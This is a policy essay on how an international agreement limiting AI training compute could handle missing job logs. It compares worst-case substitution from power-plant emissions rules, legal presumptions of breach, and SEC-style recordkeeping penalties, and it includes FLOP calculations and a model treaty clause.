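It is hard to say how much of this is due to the substitution rule. The same plants must also pass regular quality tests, file electronic reports every quarter and accept audits, and nobody has a comparison group of plants without the rule. Schakenbach and colleagues credit the substitution rule and the quality tests together. They had helped to run the program, so they are not neutral, but they admit that the good results took several years of work with the plants. An AI agreement would probably not start with 99.8 percent of its records either.

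### Converting missing hours into FLOP

To apply the rule to a data center, the verifier has to convert missing hours into computation. The most that the chips could have done in a gap is

chips × hours × 3,600 × rated FLOP per second.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, can do 3.6 × 10²² FLOP in an hour, so about 28 unlogged hours could hide a run of that size.

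They chose a low ceiling because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they consider a ceiling that is too high much worse than one that is too low. Several existing models exceed it by a small factor. For example, they estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. *AI Training*, a closely related treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, has the same two thresholds and also bans post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP.

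The table shows how long a gap in the logs of a whole cluster would have to be to reach each threshold.

| Cluster | 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

A gap that affects only part of a cluster has a smaller worst-case figure. If the logs of 500 chips out of 10,000 disappear for 28 hours, the missing work is at most 5 × 10²² FLOP. Separate gaps should be added together, because an operator can pause a training run, save a checkpoint and continue in the next gap.

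Power-plant standards would be far too lax for AI agreements. Under Part 75, a monitor can miss 438 of its last 8,760 hours and still qualify for the most lenient gap-filling formulas. In 438 hours, 10,000 H100s could complete nearly 16 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Even in the 18 hours that the median SO₂ monitor misses, that cluster could perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and 100,000 chips could perform six times the ceiling. An agreement that tolerates some loss (through an error budget, say) should therefore state the tolerance in FLOP rather than as a percentage of hours.

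The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is an assumption. Chips seldom reach their rated speed, and Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves about 50 percent of it. But the H100 is rated about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit formats on which the usual figure is based. A strict worst case would assume 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, so 14 unlogged hours would be enough. With 8-bit arithmetic at half speed, the two adjustments cancel out and the answer is again 28 hours.

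Cautious assumptions can also create gaps where no record is missing. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier calculates how many chip-hours the operator has accounted for by dividing its declared operations by the number an efficient chip would perform in an hour. Suppose the verifier assumes 50 percent of rated speed, but an honest operator with inefficient software reaches only 30 percent. The operator can then account for only 60 percent of its chip time. On 10,000 H100s, the other 40 percent of a year would be enough for more than a hundred forbidden runs at rated speed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume an efficiency achievable in practice and help the operator reach it, perhaps with payment. That is sensible, but the two sides then have to negotiate the worst case, and the operator will argue for a low efficiency figure.

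### How a power record narrows the gap

A verifier that has lost the job logs may still have readings from a power meter. If the cluster lost electricity, the meter shows it and the substituted figure for those hours is zero. If the chips stayed on, the readings still set an upper limit:

hidden operations ≤ (metered energy − lowest possible overhead) ÷ lowest energy per operation.

This section applies the energy half of Kimpson and colleagues' method to hours with no declared work to subtract. They estimate that an A100 chip's overhead, the power it draws without computing anything, is between 59.8 and 101 watts. The least energy-intensive operation they measured added 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

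Suppose the job logs for 32,000 A100s are missing for 28 hours. In 16-bit arithmetic, the usual choice for training, this cluster is about as fast as 10,000 H100s, so the gap could hide 10²⁴ FLOP. But the power meter shows that each chip drew only 80 watts on average. At least 59.8 watts of this was overhead, which leaves at most 20.2 watts for computing. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that allows 4 × 10¹³ operations per second on each chip, or 1.3 × 10²³ operations across the cluster over the whole gap, about an eighth of the worst case without the power record.

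The new figure is still above the 10²³ limit on post-training, but it assumes that a cheat would use only 0.51 picojoules per operation, which is what the chips used when multiplying zeros, a useless task. When Kimpson and colleagues ran part of a real language model on ordinary text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, and at that rate the gap could hold only 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. They warn that 2.53 picojoules is not a minimum for all useful computation, so an agreement that adopted it would no longer be using a true worst case. They also took their readings from the chips' own energy counters. A meter on the power cable would also pick up cooling and conversion losses, so the range for overhead would have to be wider.

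The power record helps mainly when the chips were close to idle. Above about 220 watts per chip, the formula allows more operations than an A100 can perform in 16-bit arithmetic, so the verifier has to use the 10²⁴ FLOP figure again. Many gaps will involve power use above that level, because operators have reason to keep expensive chips busy.

For busy chips, the verifier needs to know what declared work they were doing, perhaps from stored prompts and answers that survived the loss of the job logs. It can then re-run this work, measure the energy it takes and see how much of the chips' energy use remains unexplained. Under Kimpson and colleagues' tightest bound of 5.9 percent of capacity, hiding 10²⁴ FLOP on the example cluster would take about 470 hours of missing logs, or nearly 20 days. But that bound requires the verifier to know the chips' clock speed during the gap. Without the clock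 speed, re-running the work achieves almost nothing, and no method of establishing it is ready for use.

Recordings of a chip's electric current might reveal what type of work it did, though not how much. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a check fitted to recordings of permitted work detected all 188 episodes in which the experimenter hid training among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. If such a recording covered a gap and showed no sign of training, the verifier could reasonably fill the gap with a very low figure. The check also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a monitor each would produce over a thousand false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate. The whole experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings, so it is too early to write this method into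 a treaty.

Either kind of second record is useful only if the operator can't alter it and it survives whatever destroyed the first. So the verifier should own the meter and store its readings somewhere other than the operator's log server.

### A price for emissions, a ceiling for training

Part 75 works as well as it does partly because plants pay for their emissions by the ton. *Emission monitoring, reporting, and verification (MRV) for U.S. cap and trade programs* (Schreifels, 2012) explains that each plant must surrender allowances for every ton it reports. If a formula overstates the total by 12 tons, the plant only has to buy 12 more allowances, and nobody accuses it of anything.

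On 10,000 H100s, 27 unlogged hours would come to slightly less than the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 29 hours to slightly more. The operator can't pay to get back under the limit, so the verifier has to decide what the higher figure means. If the verifier takes it to mean that the operator trained a forbidden model, the rule becomes a presumption of guilt that an honest operator could trigger by losing 0.3 percent of a year's logs. Approval is required from 10²² FLOP, so nearly every gap on a large cluster would count as an unapproved run.

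Even a low worst-case figure can be enough for a violation. An operator with permission for a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP needs only 2.8 unlogged hours to train the same model past the ceiling. The verifier has to add the gap's worst-case compute to the largest run it might have extended, so how serious a gap is depends partly on the operator's other declarations.

The Part 75 formulas also assume that the missing hours resembled the recorded ones. This is usually fair for a power plant burning the same coal, and section 75.34 covers the main exception. But a data center operator can switch from customers' requests to secret training within minutes, and a cheating operator would do so just when the logs stop. If the recorded hours contain no unexplained work, the average of the hours before and after the gap is zero, and so is the 90th percentile of the last 720 hours. The physical maximum is the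 only figure that a cheating operator can't influence through its own past logs.

Filling every gap with the maximum, though, gives up one of the rule's attractions, which is that the hourly figure rises as record-keeping gets worse. Section 75.34 is probably a better model for AI than the four sulfur dioxide formulas. The operator would be assigned the maximum, reduced only as far as independent records showed that the chips were idle or doing permitted work. This would reward operators for accepting more meters.

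An agreement could also give each operator a yearly total for permitted training and deduct the substituted figure from it. An operator allowed 5 × 10²³ FLOP that lost ten hours of logs for 10,000 H100s would have 1.4 × 10²³ left. MIRI's draft limits individual runs, not yearly totals, so this would be an additional rule. It would work for accidental losses and small gaps, but a government that wanted a forbidden model enough might give up some permitted training to get one. The Clean Air Act requires a plant to offset its excess tons the following year, but a trained model can't be offset that way because its owner can keep using and copying it.

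Substitution is therefore easiest to defend in compute accounting, where the verifier needs a worst-case figure for each gap to total the unexplained work. If the total, including any run the gaps could have extended, stays below the ceiling, the verifier can close the matter without asking why the records are missing. If it doesn't, the verifier has shown only that a violation was possible.

Some missing records have no sensible substitute. Job logs and power readings measure quantities, but a lost training transcript also leaves open which data the operator used and whether the run began from random weights. Missing chips are hard to replace with a worst-case figure too. A thousand unaccounted-for H100s could have done 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, 30 times the ceiling, and few governments would accept that figure as a routine bookkeeping entry. Nuclear inspectors faced with missing material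 investigate before they draw conclusions.

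## Second view: presume a breach unless it is disproved

When the worst-case figure for the gaps in an operator's records exceeds the training limit, the verifier knows only that a breach was possible. On the second view, the verifier should presume a breach unless the operator disproves it.

### Why the operator should carry the doubt

The operator stores and backs up the logs and decides who can delete them, so it is usually the only party that can prevent a gap. It is also the only one that can explain a gap afterwards, because it has the maintenance tickets, the surviving machines and the engineers who were on duty. If the verifier had to prove a breach without any of these, every lost log would help the operator, especially one with a forbidden run to hide.

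Preventing gaps in the records is also fairly cheap, since storage costs little compared with the chips. Chip design could make some gaps hard to cause by accident. Shavit describes a design in which a chip saves a fingerprint of its weights, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and can't resume work until the server acknowledges it, so the chip stops if the connection fails.

A presumption of breach also changes a covert adversary's incentives. Cankaya argues that deterrence requires the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught to exceed the expected gain. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a forbidden model is worth 10 to a government and that a finding of breach would lose it 50. If the government can delete the logs and the verifier then proves a breach in only one case out of ten, the expected loss is 5 and the government gains by cheating. If a presumption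 raises the rate to nine out of ten, the expected loss is 45, which is more than the model is worth.

Shavit takes a similar position on operators that refuse the verification steps, calling refusal "an indication of guilt". That is weaker than a presumption, because an indication is only one piece of evidence. Shavit is stricter about unfinished chips on their way from the factory: if any go missing, whoever held them last is responsible for the violation. Large losses of finished chips lead only to an investigation, perhaps because chips in use do break, while unfinished chips are guarded and seldom disappear by accident.

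### Three ways to fail a check

Cankaya's working draft of June 2026 treats missing records more strictly than other failures. When the verifier challenges a record, each side's own computer re-runs the work inside the sealed checking environment. The check can fail in three ways:

- The record is missing or does not match its hash. The operator has failed the challenge outright.
- The record matches, but the re-run does not reproduce the output. The operator may have described the work falsely or done different work, or the equipment may be faulty, so an investigation follows.
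- The checking computers disagree with each other. No result leaves the environment, and the disagreement itself leads to an investigation.

The difference makes sense given who could have caused each failure. Only the operator stores the records. The hashes come from the verifier's network taps, which could malfunction, but the operator sees every hash as it goes out and recomputes it from its own copy of the traffic. If the operator raised no objection at the time, it has little basis for blaming the tap a year later.

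A failed re-run has more possible causes. One reader of the forum version of Cankaya's draft objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent an exact match. Cankaya replied that a finished model normally gives identical results when it answers prompts under fixed conditions, but also suggested relying on audits of finished models until the checks on training are ready. If every mismatch counted as an outright failure, many honest operators would therefore fail, at least in checks on training.

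Treating missing records strictly may push violators toward tactics that are treated more leniently. Instead of deleting a record, a violator could hand over the genuine one with false instructions for re-running it, and face an investigation instead of an outright failure. Another objection in the forum discussion was that a violator could hide among the false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. So the agreement would also need to limit how many re-runs an operator may fail.

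Cankaya leaves open what a failed challenge proves about secret training. One missing customer prompt proves almost nothing, but a random sample lets the verifier estimate how much is missing overall. If 3 records out of 1,000 are missing, the best estimate is that 0.3 percent of all the operator's records are missing. Assuming each record covers the same amount of chip time, the missing records for 10,000 H100s would cover about 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year, just below the 10²⁴ ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error, so the verifier should draw a larger one before presuming anything.

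### Presumptions in existing law

Courts and legislators have long backed duties to keep or produce records with presumptions. The US Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co* (1946) dealt with missing records of working time. Section 73 of Britain's Value Added Tax Act 1994 (*Part IV Administration, collection and enforcement*) covers businesses without proper books. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), deals with companies that withhold evidence about their products. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a similar rule for AI in an AI Liability Directive, which it has since withdrawn.

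| Subject | Trigger | Presumed fact | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wages | The employer's time records are inadequate, and the worker proves that some work went unpaid | The amount of work that the worker's evidence reasonably suggests | Evidence of the exact amount, or that the inference is unreasonable |
| UK value added tax | The business fails to keep the documents needed to verify its returns, or the returns look wrong | The tax due, to the best of the tax authority's judgment | Evidence that the figure is wrong |
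| EU product liability | The claimant has a plausible case, and the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has | The product was defective | Evidence that it was not |
| EU AI liability (withdrawn) | The company disobeys a court order to disclose or preserve evidence | The company broke the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove | Evidence that it did not |

The Mt. Clemens pottery in Michigan employed about 1,200 people. They could clock in up to 14 minutes before a shift, but the company counted their time only from the next quarter-hour, so a worker could lose 56 minutes a day. Seven workers and their union sued. An appeals court dismissed the case because they could offer only an estimated average of the overtime. The US Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that demanding such precision would "place a premium on an employer's failure to keep proper records". Even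 an employer that had made an honest mistake about what counted as work had to accept an estimate.

But the workers still had to prove that they had done unpaid work, and the inference covered only the amount of it. The Court rejected the claim to the full 56 minutes because nobody had shown that work began as soon as people clocked in. But it held that the company owed workers for walking to their benches and for tasks such as putting on aprons, unless the time was negligible.

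Under a similar rule in a training agreement, the verifier would first have to prove that an undeclared run took place, perhaps with a leaked copy of the model. It could then estimate the run's size because the logs were missing. Suppose a former employee testifies that the run used about 1,000 H100s for two weeks. That is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at rated speed, which is above the ceiling, but 6 × 10²³ at the 50 percent of rated speed that training commonly achieves, which is below it. A substitution rule would use the higher figure, while a reasonable inference would probably be the lower one, which would stand unless the operator had better evidence. This seems fair, but it doesn't help a verifier that has found only a gap in the logs.

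The British tax rule requires no proof that the business hid anything. HMRC's *VAEC1410*, part of the tax authority's manual, reminds officers that the law requires them to use their best judgment, and businesses can challenge the result before a tribunal. In one case before the First-tier Tribunal, an officer found that almost 30 percent of the purchase documents she was checking were missing or had different papers in their place. The company said a flood had destroyed the previous four years' documents. She refused to let it deduct tax on its purchases, then cut the bill by about £15,000 when it produced other evidence. The tribunal concluded that the company had not lost its records in a flood.

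The sums can be large for a small business. In the Upper Tribunal case *Kingsley Douglas v HMRC*, HMRC had assessed a sole trader for about £140,000, partly because it believed he did not have the till rolls. He had lost his first appeal. Other businesses succeed, and the First-tier Tribunal (2021) set aside an assessment against one that HMRC suspected of hiding cash sales.

An AI verifier could likewise estimate an operator's undeclared computation from power readings, the cluster's usual efficiency and any other surviving evidence, and the operator could use other records to reduce the estimate. The disputes would also resemble those over tax. In *Parvaiz Akhtar v The Commissioners for HMRC*, for example, the taxpayer objected to an amount that HMRC had added for one day's missing sales. Estimation lets an official consider the circumstances, which a substitution formula does not, but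 it would give rival governments more to argue about.

The Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the company fails to do so, the court can presume that the product was defective. A company that no longer has a record can reply that the record is not at its disposal, so the rule applies much more clearly to companies that refuse to disclose records than to those that have lost them.

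If a training agreement copied this rule, the verifier would need grounds for suspicion, such as unexplained power use, before it could demand the logs. It could presume a breach if the operator withheld them, but the agreement would need extra wording to cover logs the operator had lost. Another part of the directive could help when only some records survive. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, the court must presume the defect once the claimant shows it is likely. A 92 percent probability of a breach would meet that test, but a 29 percent probability would not.

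The European Commission's proposal would have gone further by covering orders to preserve evidence. A company that deleted a log after such an order would have faced the presumption, but a company that refused an informal request made before the claimant went to court would not. The Commission limited these orders to high-risk AI systems because the AI Act already required their providers and users to keep records. A second presumption linked a company's fault to what its AI system did. It did not apply if the company had only failed to file documents, or if the claimant in a high-risk case could reasonably get enough evidence elsewhere.

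In a training agreement, the verifier could order an operator to preserve particular logs as soon as something looked wrong, and presume a breach if any of them later disappeared. An operator could still delete logs before the order arrived, so the agreement would also need a standing duty to keep them.

Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the European Commission dropped the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). The withdrawal is only weak evidence against presumptions, since the dispute concerned the whole proposal and a similar rule survived in the Product Liability Directive.

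### A model clause

None of these rules fits training records unchanged. The draft below borrows from all of them, with figures that negotiators could alter.

1. Trigger: This article applies if the operator fails, within 7 days of a written request, to produce a required record that matches its commitment, and if all its gaps in the past 12 months, together with any declared run they could have extended, could contain more than 10²⁴ FLOP. It does not apply to gaps that the verifier's equipment caused.
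2. Presumed fact: An independent panel shall presume that the operator carried out a training run above the limit.
3. Rebuttal: The operator must show that it probably did not carry out such a run. It may use surviving copies that match their commitments, readings from meters that it cannot alter, re-runs of randomly chosen work, and inspections of chips and cables. If independent evidence shows that an accident or an outsider caused the loss, the presumption lapses and the verifier must prove any breach.
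4. Deadline: The operator has 30 days after the verifier's notice to submit its evidence, and the panel may extend this once by 30 days. The panel then has 30 days to decide. Until it does, the operator must preserve all related evidence, and no party may treat the presumption as a finding.

The trigger is the ceiling itself because nearly every gap in a large cluster's records would exceed the lower threshold for approval. The third paragraph is harsher than Idaho's rule on presumptions, which would only require the operator to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to doubt the breach. A violator will have prepared that much evidence before deleting any records. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would be too strict, because few honest operators could prove that thoroughly what their chips did not do.

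Suppose an operator with 10,000 H100s has lost 30 hours of job logs, a gap that could hide about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but still has its customers' prompts and the answers. The verifier re-runs 300 randomly chosen pieces of this work and finds no errors. According to a table in Cankaya's draft, this gives 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the pieces are false. If the pieces represent equal amounts of chip time and account for all 30 hours, only about 10²² FLOP remains in doubt.

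Declared work will rarely account for all the chip time. If it accounts for 60 percent, the remaining time could have supplied about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the ceiling, so the operator still rebuts the presumption. With 100,000 chips and otherwise identical evidence, the unexplained compute is ten times larger and the operator fails. The largest operators would therefore need much better secondary records than smaller ones.

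The deadline has to allow time for the re-runs. In 30 days, a trusted cluster of 100 similar chips could repeat only about 7 hours of work by 10,000 chips, so it would have to re-run samples. Cankaya also notes that consequences must come in time to deter cheating. The model clause allows up to 97 days from the first request, and the operator in the example could finish a forbidden run in 28 hours, so the procedure can't stop the run. It could help deter one by making a violator expect a finding within months.

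### How often the presumption would be wrong

The presumption works well only if most honest operators can rebut it. In the earlier example, 12 violators and about 29 honest operators out of 1,000 left a gap in their records. Suppose every gap is large enough to trigger the presumption, four out of five honest operators can rebut it, and no violator can. About 6 honest operators are then found in breach alongside the 12 violators, so about a third of the findings are wrong. If the rate of accidental loss falls from 3 percent to 0.1 percent, fewer than 2 percent of the findings are wrong.

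The honest operators most likely to fail to disprove a breach are those that lost the job logs and the secondary evidence at once, for instance in a building fire. A presumption would therefore work better if the agreement required copies at a second site from the start, because without them the verifier might punish an operator for bad luck.

The risk also adds up for a government responsible for many operators. Suppose a state has 50 large clusters, and each independently has a 1.2 percent chance a year of losing records by accident. The state then has about a 45 percent chance each year of facing at least one presumption of breach. Even if its operators can rebut four out of five presumptions, the chance of at least one false finding is about 11 percent a year and 70 percent over ten years. A government that intended to comply might well reject a treaty with those odds.

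### When the accused is a state

Most of the legal precedents are disputes over money between a worker and an employer, a customer and a manufacturer, or a business and its own tax authority. The closest case against a state body, over deleted data from a Moscow anti-doping laboratory, concerned sport. A taxpayer can recover money on appeal if a tribunal gets a tax bill wrong, but a government that wrongly concludes another has trained a forbidden model may resume its own training, and a later correction won't undo that training.

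Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Before the 2003 invasion, the American and British governments treated Iraq's failure to account for old weapons as a sign that it still had them. Searchers later found no such stockpiles.

A rival state may also be able to cause the gap. Workers could not normally get into the pottery's office and destroy the time cards, but Cankaya assumes that both the operator's side and the verifier's side have the most advanced hacking capabilities. A government that wanted an excuse to leave the agreement could delete the other side's logs and rely on the presumption. The model clause lets the operator argue that an outsider was responsible, but a skilled attacker would try to leave no evidence. This seriously weakens the claim that the operator alone can prevent a gap.

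Secrecy also makes rebuttal harder. Chips may have been doing permitted but classified work during the gap, and a government might accept a finding of breach rather than reveal that work. Courts applying the Product Liability Directive can take measures to protect trade secrets. Cankaya's sealed environment could protect a state's secrets in a similar way, because if it finds no problem, it may release only the hashes it has checked.

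It also matters who decides. The workers at the pottery and the British taxpayers could go to a court or tribunal that the other side did not control. A rival government acting as verifier would be both accuser and judge, so the model clause gives the decision to a panel. Negotiators would still have to agree on the panel's members, and the accused state might ignore its decision.

One compromise is to put the presumption in national law, so that each government applies it to its own companies, with fines and appeals much like those in tax cases. The treaty would presume a breach only if a state withheld records it still had or obstructed an inspection. This might work well against a company that trains a forbidden model on its own. It would not help in the worst case that Cankaya plans for, where the government is behind the secret training, because that government would be unlikely to enforce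 the presumption against itself.

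## Third view: punish the missing record and infer nothing more

On the third view, the agreement should punish a missing record as an offense in itself and require other evidence to prove secret training. Assigning a worst-case figure or presuming a breach, by contrast, means drawing a conclusion from the missing record about what the chips were doing. The closest working model comes from American securities regulators, who have fined firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep messages.

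### The case for a separate offense

Failure to produce a required record is easy to prove, because the operator either produces a file that matches its commitment or doesn't. The two sides may argue about whether the agreement required the log or how long the operator had to find it, but nobody has to reconstruct how a file was deleted or estimate how much computing the chips could have done.

The charge of losing a record is also accurate. In the earlier example, about 41 operators would face accusations of secret training under a presumption, and only 12 would be guilty. But all 41 lost a record they had agreed to keep. A government can admit the loss, accept the penalty and stay in the agreement without much embarrassment.

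A penalty for every lost log, even in years when nobody suspects anyone, also gives operators a reason to test their backups before any dispute begins. The model clause for a presumption gives small operators less reason to do so, because someone with 1,000 H100s and no declared run to extend could lose 11 days of logs in a year before the clause applied.

### What brokers must write down

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Its Rule 17a-3 lists the records these firms must make, and Rule 17a-4 specifies how long and in what form they must keep them.

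The basic record under Rule 17a-3 (eCFR, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) is the blotter, an itemized daily list of every purchase, sale, delivery and payment. A broker or dealer must also keep ledgers, an account for each customer, and a record of where each security is, including any differences between that record and its counts. At least once a month, it must draw up a trial balance to prove that the ledgers add up.

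The firm must also write a memorandum of every order, even if no trade follows. The memorandum gives the time the order arrived, any change or cancellation, and usually the people responsible. A compute log should record failed and canceled jobs in the same way. If operators had to log only finished jobs, an operator could explain a gap in the log as a job that crashed.

eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* gives the retention periods in Rule 17a-4. Firms keep blotters, ledgers and customer accounts for at least six years. They keep order memoranda, bank statements and business communications for at least three. In both cases the records must stay in an easily accessible place for the first two years. A firm that leaves the business must still keep its old records until the period ends, and one that stores them with another company remains responsible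 for them. An AI agreement would need both of these provisions. Otherwise a data center could escape the duty by closing down or by blaming its storage provider.

### Write-once storage and audit trails

When the SEC first accepted electronic records from brokers in 1997, it required a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, such as a CD-ROM. This is known as "write once, read many", or WORM. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the SEC worried about forgery and whether electronic storage was reliable and accessible. Brokers disliked the requirement because their data changed constantly. They kept one set of records for daily work and a second set in WORM format for the regulator, but typically sent the everyday set when the regulator asked for records.

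In October 2022 the SEC adopted an alternative that lets a broker use an ordinary database if the system keeps an audit trail, a time-stamped history of each record. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that the trail must include every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The system must be able to re-create the original after any change. Brokers had to comply by May 2023. According to Sidley, another law firm, the SEC reasoned that the audit-trail option, like WORM, sets a "specific and testable outcome". An inspector can change a test record and check whether the system restores the original.

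Suppose a data center's scheduler records that a job used 2,000 chips for eight hours, and an engineer later corrects the chip count to 1,800. A WORM system keeps the original entry and adds the corrected one. An audit-trail system shows 1,800 but preserves the old count, the time of the change and the engineer's name. If the system can't recover the old count, the operator has broken the storage rule, even if the correction was accurate.

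Audit trails would suit schedulers, which update their records all day. But the company that keeps the records also runs the software that writes the trail, and a determined company or government could alter both the records and the trail. An AI agreement should therefore add a cryptographic safeguard, such as hashes held by the verifier.

Brokers must also keep either a backup system that meets the same storage requirements or some other form of redundancy. Davis Polk notes that the SEC expects the alternative to be at least as good as a backup. A broker therefore can't excuse a missing record by blaming a single disk failure.

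Finally, someone must be able to give regulators the records if the firm fails to. Until the 2022 changes, this had to be an outside company with its own access, which many brokers feared would put their data at risk. Brokers may now instead name a senior executive who signs a promise to supply the records. The executive may appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists but stays responsible.

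The table carries these elements over to a compute log.

| Rule for brokers | Counterpart for a data center |
|---|---|
| Daily blotter | Daily list of jobs, with the chips used and start and end times |
| Memorandum of every order, executed or not | Entry for every job submitted, including failed and canceled ones |
| Record of securities, with count differences | Chip inventory, with any difference from a physical count |
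| Monthly trial balance | Monthly check that declared jobs account for the available chip time |
| Six or three years, the first two within easy reach | Several years for job lists and transcripts, with recent ones ready for inspection |
| WORM storage or an audit trail | Either one, with hashes sent to the verifier |
| Backup or equal redundancy | Second copy at another site |
| Executive or outside company able to supply the records | Named executive at a private company, outside custodian at a state-run site |

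The last row would be the hardest to negotiate. An executive at a state-run data center will probably obey the government before the verifier, so an outside custodian is safer there. But governments have more to fear than brokers do from giving an outsider access to their records. To reduce that risk, the custodian could hold an encrypted copy, provided the agreement treats a lost key as a lost record.

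### The messaging cases

The SEC's best-known use of these rules began in December 2021, when JPMorgan's broker-dealer agreed to pay $125 million. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) reports that employees, including managing directors and other supervisors, often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The firm kept none of these messages. When the SEC subpoenaed the firm during those years, the firm frequently failed to search employees' personal devices for relevant records. Investigators received some evidence late or not at all.

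The SEC then pursued other firms in groups. The table shows the first case and three of the later groups.

| Date | Firms | Total penalties | Firms that reported themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million | None |
| August 2024 | 26 | $392.75 million | Three, which paid $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million |
| September 2024 | 12 | $88.2 million | One, which paid nothing |
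| January 2025 | 12 | $63.1 million | One, which paid $600,000 |

The August penalty figures come from The 40 Act Blog and the September ones from InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties* (2024). By the end of fiscal 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and obtained over $2 billion, according to figures quoted in BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues*. The SEC later reported 95 actions and $2.3 billion. The two counts differ partly because one action can cover several related companies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, also brought cases over the same conduct, and Compliance Week's *Table* puts the two agencies' combined penalties at nearly $3.6 billion.

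In August 2024, the three firms that reported themselves paid an average of about $3.9 million, while the other 23 averaged $16.6 million. Some of the difference may reflect the size of the firms, so the discount for self-reporting could be larger or smaller than the gap between these averages.

The SEC penalized twelve firms for failing to keep messages, without finding that the messages revealed fraud. The only charges in *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025) are failing to keep required records and failing to supervise the staff who should have kept them. The SEC did need to know that the messages concerned the firms' business, because the rule covers only business messages.

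A missing compute log would be easier to notice than missing text messages. Nobody outside a bank knows how many texts its traders sent, which helps explain how JPMorgan's practice lasted almost three years while the SEC was asking for documents. An inspector can find a day with no logged jobs by comparing the job log with the chip inventory, although this misses any chips the operator left out of the inventory.

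### Did the fines last?

American brokers have had to keep records since the 1930s, but the duty alone did not ensure compliance. JPMorgan's supervisors openly ignored the rule on messages. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the fines made firms work harder at keeping records. That seems likely, but nobody has published a count of lost messages before and after the fines, like EPA's figures for missing emissions data.

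The SEC then changed course. The January 2025 settlements, reached in the last days of the previous leadership, were already milder. Under the new chairman, Paul Atkins, the SEC filed no cases of this type in the rest of fiscal 2025, according to FTI Consulting's *SEC FY 2025 Results*. In April 2026 it called the earlier cases a misallocation of resources that had identified "no direct investor harm", in a statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

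The SEC still enforces some compliance rules. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that enforcement actions of all kinds fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 348 in fiscal 2026, and that the agency prioritized fraud. The SEC still brought some cases over "blue sheets", the trading data that brokers must supply on request, and gave credit for self-reporting. The rule requiring brokers to keep their messages also remained in force.

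The third view depends on a steady penalty, but large fines for missing messages lasted only a little over three years. They may have been easier to abandon because, as the third view recommends, they didn't depend on what the messages contained, which can make a penalty look like a fine for bad paperwork. The SEC countered that impression in 2021 by pointing to the investigations that JPMorgan's missing messages had hindered. A verifier could make the same argument about missing training logs, but a new government might find it no more persuasive than the SEC's new leadership did.

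Apex Clearing had settled earlier, in August 2024, accepting a penalty and a list of improvements that brought it under closer supervision by FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. The firms that settled in January 2025 avoided this supervision, so Apex asked the SEC to change its terms to match. The SEC refused by two votes to one. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), holding that a better deal for someone else was not the kind of changed circumstance that justifies reopening a settlement.

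Brokers have to accept such a ruling, but a government that sees its rival get a lighter penalty for the same lapse can withdraw from the agreement. So an AI agreement should include a fixed schedule of penalties and leave little discretion to whoever later runs the enforcement body.

### Destroying records on purpose

A fine for any missing record treats a failed disk and a deliberate deletion alike. American law handles deliberate deletion separately. Section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress passed in July 2002, makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison (CustomsMobile, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*).

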